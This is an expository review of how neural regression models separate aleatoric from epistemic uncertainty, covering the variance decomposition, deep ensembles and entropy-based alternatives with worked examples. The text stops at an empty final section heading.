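# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural regression: the standard variance decomposition and its alternatives

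## How a neural network predicts a number and its uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, is the part they attribute to randomness in the outcome, and it remains even for someone who knows exactly how the outcome depends on the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is the part they attribute to not knowing that dependence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

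The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is older than deep learning. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* that engineers used it in risk and reliability analysis. Applying it to a neural network requires additional methods, because an ordinary network outputs a prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty.

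### Regression as learning a distribution

In regression the outcome y is a number, such as a depth, a temperature or the weeks a bearing will last, and x stands for the inputs. The inputs rarely fix the outcome. Two bearings with identical vibration readings fail in different weeks, so what there is to learn is a whole distribution of y for each x, written p(y | x). A common assumption is that this distribution is Gaussian:

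$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2(x))$$

Here f(x) is the true mean, ε is the noise and σ²(x) is the noise variance. Noise is homoscedastic if its variance is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if its variance changes with the input. Heteroscedastic noise is more realistic in many applications. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of estimating depth from a photograph, where a textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate but a featureless wall should not.

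The Gaussian form is convenient, but it sometimes describes the data poorly. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) use a toy problem in which y lies near 10 sin x half the time and near 10 cos x the other half. A mean and a variance are a poor summary of such data because the mean falls between the two curves, where there may be hardly any outcomes.

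### The mean-variance network

A standard regression network has one output and is trained on squared error, so it learns to approximate f(x) but does not estimate σ²(x). A mean-variance network has two outputs, a predicted mean μ̂(x) and a predicted noise variance σ̂²(x).

The obvious obstacle is that the training data contain outcomes but no variances, so the second output has no target to aim at. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, got around this with maximum likelihood: adjust the weights until the observed outcomes are as probable as possible under the predicted Gaussians. In practice that means minimising the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, which for one data point is

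$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 2\pi + \log \hat\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\hat\mu(x))^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x)}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The last term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance. With this term alone, a network could drive the loss toward zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The middle term prevents this because it grows with the predicted variance.

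Suppose a prediction misses by 2 units. Ignoring the constant term, the loss is 2.0 for a predicted variance of 1, about 1.2 for a variance of 4, and about 2.3 for a variance of 100. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, 4. Over many data points with similar inputs, the best single variance is the average squared error, which equals the noise variance if the predicted mean is right. Nix and Weigend note that training the second output amounts to fitting a separate network whose targets are the squared errors of the first.

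The Gaussian negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the minimum is therefore at the true mean and variance, though training may not reach it.

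A neural network can accurately predict the spread of its errors, at least on an easy problem. Nix and Weigend trained their network on 1,000 points from a one-dimensional function with known Gaussian noise and tested it on 100,000 new points. Of the test errors, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

Implementations differ mainly in how they keep the variance positive. Nix and Weigend pass the second output through an exponential. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), and add a floor of about one millionth. Kendall and Gal have the network predict the logarithm of the variance, which they find numerically more stable. The method has otherwise hardly changed. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) criticise it in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation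 with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, but call it the de facto standard. *Halo* (2026), a forecasting paper, presents evidence that a variance output can improve the point forecast as well as supply an error bar.

### What a single network leaves out

Training a mean-variance network produces one setting of the weights, though many others would fit the data about as well. The network's variance output estimates how widely outcomes scatter around its prediction at inputs like the current one. If the training data contain no such inputs, the loss never constrained the variance output there, so its value is an extrapolation and may be large or tiny. Kendall and Gal therefore argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

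In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained a five-layer network on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used it to extrapolate well beyond the end of the record. The ordinary network predicted a senseless value and gave no estimate of uncertainty. With the sampling method described below, the same network still predicted a senseless value, but with a wide band of uncertainty around it.

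What the single network lacks is any record of the other functions that the data would have allowed. A second-order distribution supplies one. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper introducing a software package for uncertainty estimation, put it in terms of what the model returns: a first-order predictor maps each input to a distribution over outcomes, and a second-order predictor maps each input to a distribution over such distributions. In Gaussian regression, that means a distribution over pairs of mean and variance. Averaging over the candidates gives the final prediction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, write this as

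$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid \theta, x)\, q(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta$$

where θ stands for the parameters of one candidate and q for the weight that the second-order distribution gives it. The variance of y under this averaged prediction is the predictive variance. In practice the integral is usually a plain average over a handful of networks or samples.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) lists three methods among the most common ways of getting those candidates.

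Bayesian neural networks are the most principled approach. The modeller places a prior distribution over the weights, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, which raises the probability of weights that explain the data better. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution, typically one with a separate mean and standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that follow the posterior more faithfully, but it requires much more computation.

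Dropout sampling takes less computation and needs no extra parameters. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani keep it switched on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and so gives a slightly different answer. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference in a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. However, the samples tend to stay close to a single solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

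A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five mean-variance networks and average their predicted distributions with equal weight. They also tried giving each network its own resampled version of the data, an older statistical practice, and found that it made performance worse. An ensemble of five requires five training runs instead of one, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, based on several independent benchmarks.

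Some ensembles omit the variance output. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses ten networks that differ only in their random seed. Each makes a single-valued prediction of a simulated crash, and the spread of the ten predictions serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Such an ensemble does not estimate the noise. Other networks, trained with a special loss, output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass.

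### Why anyone wants two numbers

Suppose a network predicts that a bearing will last 120 weeks, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 15 weeks. Two quite different situations could produce this prediction.

In one case, the vibration sensor is noisy, but the training data include hundreds of similar bearings. Five networks all predict a mean of 120 weeks with a variance of 58. In the other case, the bearing runs at a speed that appears nowhere in the training data. The five networks predict means of 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130 weeks, each with a variance of 8. The averaged prediction has a mean of 120 and a variance of 58 in both cases, so someone who sees only the interval cannot tell them apart. In the second case, by the law of total variance, 8 of the 58 comes from the predicted noise and 50 from the spread of the means.

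The sensible responses still differ. More records from the same noisy sensor will not narrow the interval much, so the operator should buy a better sensor or schedule the replacement early enough to allow for the spread. For the unfamiliar speed, the operator should run some bearings at that speed and add the results to the training data. Until then, an engineer should make the decision. Nemani and colleagues similarly advise reducing epistemic uncertainty and making decisions that allow for the risk from aleatoric uncertainty.

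Kendall and Gal give the usual definitions of the two terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and persists however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls this the most-cited definition in the deep-learning literature. In Bayesian terms, epistemic uncertainty shrinks because the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, so the candidate functions converge and only the noise remains. Kendall and Gal concluded that with very large datasets most of the epistemic uncertainty is already gone, so modelling the noise is more useful.

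Depeweg and colleagues tested whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps in choosing new data. One of their problems has noise that varies with the input, and 750 training points that are dense in the middle and at the edges but sparse in between. Total uncertainty failed to identify the sparse regions, while the epistemic part, which they measured with entropy, did so clearly. They then used each quantity to choose new training points over 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave an average test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty (higher is better). On the problem with two curves, the scores were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because the two quantities rose in the same places. These are toy problems, but they show that a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty is useful when noise and ignorance are high at different inputs.

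Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic may be irrelevant if a system must commit to a prediction immediately. Bayesians often make this point in favour of a single predictive distribution. The distinction matters when the system can abstain, wait or gather more data.

### Five views and three disputes

Researchers agree on the everyday definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but not on what to compute. In the standard decomposition, the aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means. Some critics keep the second-order distribution but would replace variance with entropy or another measure. Others argue that the loss used to score the predictions determines the measure. A broader definition of epistemic uncertainty includes all avoidable error, which makes it equal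 to excess risk, the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor at the same input. Young argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can acquire next, so a definition that refers to "more data" must specify which data.

Three questions remain disputed across these views. The first is whether the variance a network learns reflects only the noise or also includes errors in the predicted mean, as Jiménez and colleagues maintain. The second is whether disagreement between networks measures the uncertainty that remains given the data or mainly reflects how the networks were trained. This is hard to check because, as *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) observes, there is no ground truth for epistemic uncertainty. The third is whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are distinct in tests on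 real problems, and whether decisions improve when they are.

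## The standard view: average predicted variance plus disagreement between predicted means

In the bearing example, the predictive variance of 58 was the sum of 8 from the predicted noise and 50 from the spread of the means. This split follows from the law of total variance, a general result in probability theory. Statisticians use the law to separate variation within groups from variation between them, and actuaries use it to decide how far a policyholder's own claims should affect the premium. In the standard view, the groups are the candidate models in the second-order distribution.

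### Deriving the split

Fix an input x and imagine producing the outcome in two steps. First pick a candidate θ from the second-order distribution, then draw y from that candidate's own distribution. Write m(θ) for the candidate's mean, v(θ) for its variance, and ȳ for the average of m(θ) over all candidates, which is also the mean of the final prediction. The distance between y and ȳ has two parts:

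$$y - \bar y = \big(y - m(\theta)\big) + \big(m(\theta) - \bar y\big)$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The square of the first part averages to the mean of v(θ), and the square of the second part averages to the variance of m(θ). There is also a cross term, twice the product of the two parts, but it averages to zero. For any one candidate the second part is a fixed number, while the first part averages to zero because y scatters evenly around its own mean. What remains is the law of total variance:

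$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The derivation requires only finite variances. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split as exact for a mixture of Gaussians, but the predicted distributions don't have to be Gaussian. For instance, *Robust and interpretable prediction of gene markers and cell types* applies the split to gene activity predicted from images of stained tissue, where the outcomes are counts and each model in the ensemble predicts a negative binomial distribution.

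### The estimator for an ensemble

An ensemble of M networks with equal weights turns both expectations into plain averages:

$$\hat\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

Here μ̄(x) is the average of the predicted means. The same formula works for dropout sampling, with M as the number of passes, and for samples from a Bayesian posterior.

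Suppose three networks predict means of 1, 2 and 3, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The aleatoric term is the average of the variances, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The average mean is 2, so the squared deviations are 1, 0 and 1, and the epistemic term is their average, 2/3. The total is 8/3, a quarter of which is epistemic. The third network predicts four times the variance of each of the others, but this disagreement raises only the aleatoric term, because the epistemic term depends only on the means.

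Many statistical programs divide squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M. In the example, this raises the epistemic term from 2/3 to 1 and the total from 8/3 to 3. The right divisor depends on what the ensemble represents. If the three networks are the whole second-order distribution, dividing by M gives the exact variance of the mixture that the ensemble uses for its predictions. If they are a sample of all the networks that other random seeds would have produced, dividing by M underestimates the variance among all those networks, on average by 20% for five networks. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this bias, but the two terms then no longer add up to the variance of the mixture.

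With five networks, the bias matters less than the noise in the estimate. If the means from different seeds follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five networks and 26% for thirty. With five networks, the estimate will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance 95% of the time, so two inputs with the same true variance can easily get epistemic estimates that differ several-fold. The aleatoric term is steadier as long as the networks predict roughly similar noise variances, because it is an average and not a measure of spread.

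The default of five networks therefore looks small for anyone who wants to estimate epistemic uncertainty, not just improve the prediction. *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials* (Wimer, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that recommend tens to hundreds of members. The averaged prediction is noisy too. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026), which is about forecast ensembles, estimates the sampling variance of an ensemble's mean as the variance of its members divided by their number.

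Sampling can also inflate the epistemic term. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) runs several climate models five times each and measures model uncertainty by the variance between the models' averages. Because each average comes from five runs, the variance between the averages includes a fifth of the variance within the models. Subtracting this excess reduced the estimated model uncertainty but did not change the paper's qualitative conclusions.

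Mean-variance networks avoid that problem because they output their means directly, but networks that generate samples do not. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) draws 40 possible disease trajectories from each of five networks. If each network's mean is the average of its 40 samples, about a fortieth of the aleatoric variance is added to the epistemic term. This contribution is negligible unless the networks nearly agree.

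### Several outputs at once

For a vector of outputs, covariance matrices replace the variances:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big)$$

In an ensemble, the epistemic matrix is the average of (μ̂ₘ − μ̄)(μ̂ₘ − μ̄)ᵀ over the networks. Its off-diagonal entries matter whenever someone adds or compares outputs. Suppose one network predicts means of (1, 1) for two outputs and another predicts (3, 3). Each output has an epistemic variance of 1. The networks predict 2 and 6 for the sum of the outputs, so the sum has an epistemic variance of 4. Adding the two variances would give 2.

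Applied papers often treat the two matrices differently. *Real-Time Dynamic Adaptive Test Assembly for Personalized Measurement of Cognitive Abilities* uses five networks to predict how difficult a test question is and how sharply it distinguishes stronger from weaker test-takers. The variance of each output includes both terms, but the covariance between the two outputs comes only from the predicted means, so it omits any correlation between the errors in the two training labels.

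Wimer and colleagues study networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms by adding up a contribution from each atom. They calculate the aleatoric variance of the total energy by adding the variances of the individual atoms, which is correct only if the atoms' errors are uncorrelated. They calculate the epistemic variance by computing the total energy with each network and taking the variance of the totals, which automatically accounts for correlations between atoms.

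### Who first separated the two terms

The formula and the labels did not arrive together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed the variance of a deep ensemble's averaged prediction, a mixture of Gaussians, as

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat\sigma_m^2(x) + \hat\mu_m^2(x)\big) - \bar\mu^2(x)$$

This is the same total as before. In the three-network example, the average of variance plus squared mean is 20/3, and subtracting 4 gives 8/3 again. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used only the total and did not name its two parts. They wanted good prediction intervals, so they replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

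One of their experiments does compare the total with something close to the epistemic term alone, the spread of predictions from several ordinary networks trained on squared error. Using this spread as the uncertainty was a common heuristic at the time. They drew 20 training points from the curve y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. Learning the variance gave better uncertainty estimates than the heuristic, and combining several networks helped most on inputs far from the training data.

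Kendall and Gal reported the two terms separately in 2017. For constant noise, they wrote the predictive variance as a fixed σ² plus the spread of the means across dropout samples. They then replaced σ² with the average of the predicted variances. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2017) called theirs the first method to deal with both kinds of uncertainty. That claim is fair if it refers to separating the two terms, but the ensemble formula already contained both.

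Because Kendall and Gal reported the terms separately, they could test whether each behaves as its definition implies. They trained networks to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the Make3D training set, which has 400 images with laser-scanned depths. They then tested them on Make3D and on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes.

| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
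|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The pattern fits the definitions well. Quadrupling the training data cut the epistemic variance by almost two thirds and barely changed the aleatoric variance. Moving to unfamiliar indoor scenes raised the epistemic variance, while the aleatoric variance fell slightly. Still, the epistemic variance was nearly six times the aleatoric variance even with all the training data, so 400 images are evidently too few to eliminate epistemic uncertainty.

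In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues derived the decomposition explicitly from the law of total variance. Their networks take an extra random input, a latent variable, so they can represent noise whose distribution has two peaks or another complicated shape. The aleatoric term includes variation from the latent variable and the added Gaussian noise, and the epistemic term includes variation from the weights. They also derived a second decomposition, based on entropy, and used the separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to let an expert weigh model error against noise when a system learns which actions to take.

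Depeweg and colleagues also suggested taking square roots, because variances are in squared units. However, the square roots of the two components do not sum to the standard deviation of the total. In the three-network example they are about 1.41 and 0.82, which sum to 2.23, but the standard deviation of the total is 1.63.

Later authors credit different papers for the variance decomposition. Gillis and Trappenberg list Lakshminarayanan and colleagues as the key reference, while *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper about classification, attributes the decomposition to Depeweg and colleagues.

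### The case for the split

The main attraction of this decomposition is that it is exact. Both terms are averages of non-negative quantities, and they sum to the total predictive variance. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026), which also offers an entropy-based alternative, calls the variance split an exact additive decomposition.

Epistemic variance also has the same units as squared error, such as square metres, so an engineer can compare the two directly. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, choose variance as their working definition of uncertainty partly because it is easy to interpret and one can calibrate it against the squared errors on known cases. They accept that the mean and variance may describe a skewed or many-peaked distribution poorly.

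Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, point out a drawback of these units. The variances grow with the scale of the predictions, so a photograph of a distant landscape may get a larger epistemic variance than a photograph of a room merely because its depths are larger. This is correct for someone who cares about errors in metres, but a nuisance for someone who wants to rank photographs by how unfamiliar they are.

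The split also takes very little computation once the predictions exist, since it needs only one pass through M means and M variances. Measures that compare every pair of networks require about M² comparisons, and Malinin and colleagues note that the mutual information of a regression ensemble, the usual entropy-based measure, has no tractable formula. Producing the predictions takes much more computation. Kendall and Gal found that the variance output added a negligible amount, but drawing 50 dropout samples often made prediction 50 times slower.

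The most fundamental argument for the split is that it gives the right answers if the model and the prior are correct. Suppose that the true relation is drawn from the prior and that the data follow the assumed noise distribution. Given the data, the true relation then follows the posterior. The epistemic term, which is the variance of the candidates' means, therefore equals the expected squared error of the averaged prediction as an estimate of the true mean. The aleatoric term equals the expected noise variance.

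A problem with no inputs shows this concretely. Someone wants to learn an unknown mean m, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals m plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 4. In Gaussian problems the inverse variances add: the prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes 1/4. After n observations the posterior variance of m is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + n/4} = \frac{4}{4+n}$$

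This is the epistemic term, since each candidate is a possible value of m. The aleatoric term is the noise variance, which is 4 for every n.

| Observations n | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |

The actual errors agree with the table. After four observations, the posterior mean is half the sample average, so its error is half of m minus half of the average noise. Both m and the average of four noise values have a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, which equals the epistemic term. The total alone is a poor measure of how much the model has learned, because between 0 and 36 observations it falls by only 18%, while the epistemic uncertainty falls by 90%.

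Wang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition*, obtain a similar result for a neural network by treating only its last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer is a linear regression on those features. For a single output, if the prior covariance of the last layer's weights is K, the epistemic term is

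$$\phi(x)^\top S^{-1} \phi(x), \qquad S = K^{-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top}{\sigma^2(x_i)}$$

With one constant feature, K = 1 and a noise variance of 4, S is 1 + N/4, and the formula reduces to the Gaussian example. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the epistemic term shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of training points grows. The formula also gives larger values at inputs whose features the training data cover poorly. However, it omits uncertainty about the features themselves, which may be a large part of a deep network's epistemic uncertainty.

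### What the identity does not guarantee

The two terms add up to the predictive variance by the law of total variance. This holds for any second-order distribution, including a set of untrained networks with random weights, so it does not establish that either term matches anything in the world.

Both uncertainty terms in the Gaussian example can be much too small if the model's assumptions are false. Suppose the true mean is 5, which the prior made very improbable. After four observations, the posterior mean is too low by 2.5 on average, and its expected squared error is 6.5. The epistemic term is still 0.5, because 4/(4 + n) depends on the number of observations and not on their values. If the noise variance is really 9, the aleatoric term in this model stays at 4 however much data arrives.

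Approximating a neural network's posterior can also introduce error. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, which they treat as the gold standard. The setting they recommend produced a similar decomposition, but others, including ordinary variational inference, did not. All of them satisfy the identity, so checking that the terms add up to the total variance would not have revealed the difference.

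Kendall and Gal's depth results also give some reason to doubt the size of the predicted variances. With all the training data, the two variances sum to about 3.3, but the root mean squared error is 3.87, which makes the mean squared error about 15. If these columns describe the same network on the same scale, its predictive variance was less than a quarter of its mean squared error. The trends in the table may still be right, since a term can fall when it should even if it is far too small.

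The two terms may also overlap. Wimer and colleagues warn that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often become coupled during training, so that their sum counts some uncertainty twice. The same error can contribute to both terms if a network's variance output has grown to cover errors in its predicted mean and the networks also disagree about that mean. Kendall and Gal saw a related effect when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty at a time. The two kinds gave similar rankings of an image's pixels, which suggested to them that each partly compensates when the other is absent.

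Sometimes the aleatoric term reflects only the choice of loss. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) includes a model that learns quantiles of the outcome, using a loss that corresponds to a particular noise distribution with constant variance. That constant can be used in the law of total variance, but it is unrelated to the noise in the data, so the paper computes the aleatoric variance from the full set of predicted quantiles.

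Whether variation counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the modeller includes in the candidate θ. Depeweg and colleagues include the weights but not the latent variable, so variation from the latent variable is aleatoric. Including both would move that variation into the epistemic term without changing the total. Gillis and Trappenberg call the corresponding entropy split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either type, depending on the model class and the features.

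### The default in current work

The split remains standard despite these reservations. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey presents it as the decomposition for regression, and *CAAL* (2026), a method for choosing which atmospheric data to label, calls it the standard decomposition. The split also applies to deep evidential regression, in which a single network outputs the second-order distribution.

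Most applications follow the same recipe with small variations. *Uncertainty‐Aware Deep Ensembles for Robust and Reliable Chemical Sensor Arrays* uses five networks to estimate gas concentrations and separates aleatoric from epistemic variance. For its classification task, identifying the gases, it measures epistemic uncertainty with mutual information. The Alzheimer's paper reports the epistemic share of the total variance at each future step of a patient's forecast. This share is easy to read, but it can fall because the aleatoric term has grown, even if the networks agree no more than before.

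*Decadal sink-source shifts of forest aboveground carbon since 1988* (Qian, Bathiany and colleagues, 2026) maps the carbon stored in the world's forests using thirty networks, five trained on the reference map for each year from 2015 to 2020. It takes the average predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the thirty predicted means as epistemic. The reference maps' own quality flags mark the changes from year to year as improbable or unrealistic in more than 95% of forested regions. Because each group of five networks learned from a different map, errors in the maps contribute to the disagreement between networks. Part of what the study labels epistemic is therefore measurement error in the training targets, which most people would call data noise.

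Qian and colleagues computed an interval for a region's total carbon by drawing 1,000 values for each grid cell from a Gaussian with that cell's mean and total variance, then adding up the cells. If the draws for different cells were independent, as the description suggests, errors in neighbouring cells mostly cancel in the sum. Noise in individual satellite readings may well cancel this way, but a network that overestimates carbon in one part of the Amazon probably overestimates it in the next part too, which would make the interval for the region too narrow. Adding up the cells within each of the thirty networks first, and then taking the variance of the totals, would have kept those shared errors in the epistemic term.

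## The view that entropy or another measure should replace variance

In the variance decomposition, the epistemic term depends only on the predicted means. Suppose two networks both predict a mean of 0, but one predicts a noise variance of 1 and the other a noise variance of 9. The epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is the average noise variance, 5. Yet the difference between the two noise predictions is epistemic uncertainty by the usual definition, because more data would show which one is closer to the truth.

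The disagreement matters when estimating the risk of rare outcomes. If a part fails whenever the outcome exceeds 4, the probability of failure is 0.003% under one network and 9% under the other. An engineer who looked only at the epistemic variance would miss this difference and conclude that there was no epistemic uncertainty.

A defender of the standard split can reply that the epistemic term is meant to capture only the expected error in the predicted mean, and that the mean is not in doubt here. That seems correct, but it narrows the claim, because a network that predicts a whole distribution can be wrong about much more than the mean.

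The same problem arises when a prediction has two peaks. Suppose that one network predicts an equal mixture of two Gaussians, with means of −3 and 3 and a variance of 1 each, and another predicts a single Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. The two predictions have the same mean and variance, so the epistemic term is again zero, even though the second network gives an outcome of 0 a density almost thirty times as high as the first does.

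The most common replacement for variance is entropy.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a density p is the average of −ln p(y) over the outcomes that p itself predicts:

$$H(p) = -\int p(y)\,\ln p(y)\,dy$$

A distribution spread over many outcomes has low density almost everywhere, so its entropy is high. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For continuous outcomes it is called differential entropy, and for a Gaussian it equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), which depends on the variance but not on the mean.

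Depeweg and colleagues' second decomposition has the same shape as the first, with entropy in place of variance:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric term is the average entropy of the candidates' predictions. The remainder, I(Y; θ), is the mutual information between the outcome and the candidate, which is how much one would expect to learn, in nats, about which candidate is right by observing a single outcome. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) uses this decomposition for regression and writes the epistemic term as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each candidate's distribution is from the averaged prediction. This term is zero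 only if all the candidates predict the same distribution, so it reflects disagreement about variances and shapes as well as means.

In the earlier example, the three networks have means of 1, 2 and 3 and variances of 1, 1 and 4. Their entropies are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.11 nats, with an average of 1.65. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The averaged prediction has a variance of 8/3, so its entropy, which is the total, is at most 1.91 nats. The mutual information is the total minus the average, so it is at most 0.26 nats. Numerical integration gives a mutual information of 0.22 nats.

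The table compares the two epistemic measures on this example and on some pairs of networks.

| Predictions | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Means 1, 2, 3; variances 1, 1, 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Means 0, 0; variances 1, 9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two peaks at ±3; one Gaussian of the same mean and variance | 0 | 0.13 |
| Means −3, 3; variances 1, 1 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Means −30, 30; variances 1, 1 | 900 | 0.69 |

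In the second and third rows, mutual information detects disagreements that variance misses. But the last two rows are evidence against using mutual information, as discussed below.

### Estimating the entropy of a mixture

The entropy of a single Gaussian has a closed form because the logarithm cancels the exponential in the density, leaving a quadratic in y whose average depends only on the mean and variance. The averaged prediction of an ensemble is a sum of Gaussians, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials does not simplify this way.

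*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to avoid the problem, both of which compare the networks in pairs. Malinin and colleagues use the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs, which has a formula for Gaussians. This average is never smaller than the mutual information, but it can be much larger. For the three networks it is 0.71 nats, more than three times the mutual information.

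Berry and Meger use pairwise distances to bound the entropy of the mixture itself. An estimator of this kind is

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-D(p_i,\,p_j)}\right]$$

where D is the distance between the predictions of networks i and j. If all the networks agree, every distance is zero and so is the estimate. If they are all far apart, only the terms with i = j survive and the estimate is ln M. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D gives an upper bound on the mutual information, and using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two densities overlap, gives a lower bound. For the three networks the bounds are 0.49 and 0.13 nats. That is a wide bracket around 0.22, although a loose bound might still rank inputs in roughly the right order.

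When there is only one output, adding up the density on a grid can make up for the lack of a formula, and a few dozen points are enough for the values in the table above. The pairwise estimates are more useful for images and other predictions with many outputs, where a grid would need far too many points.

### What entropy costs

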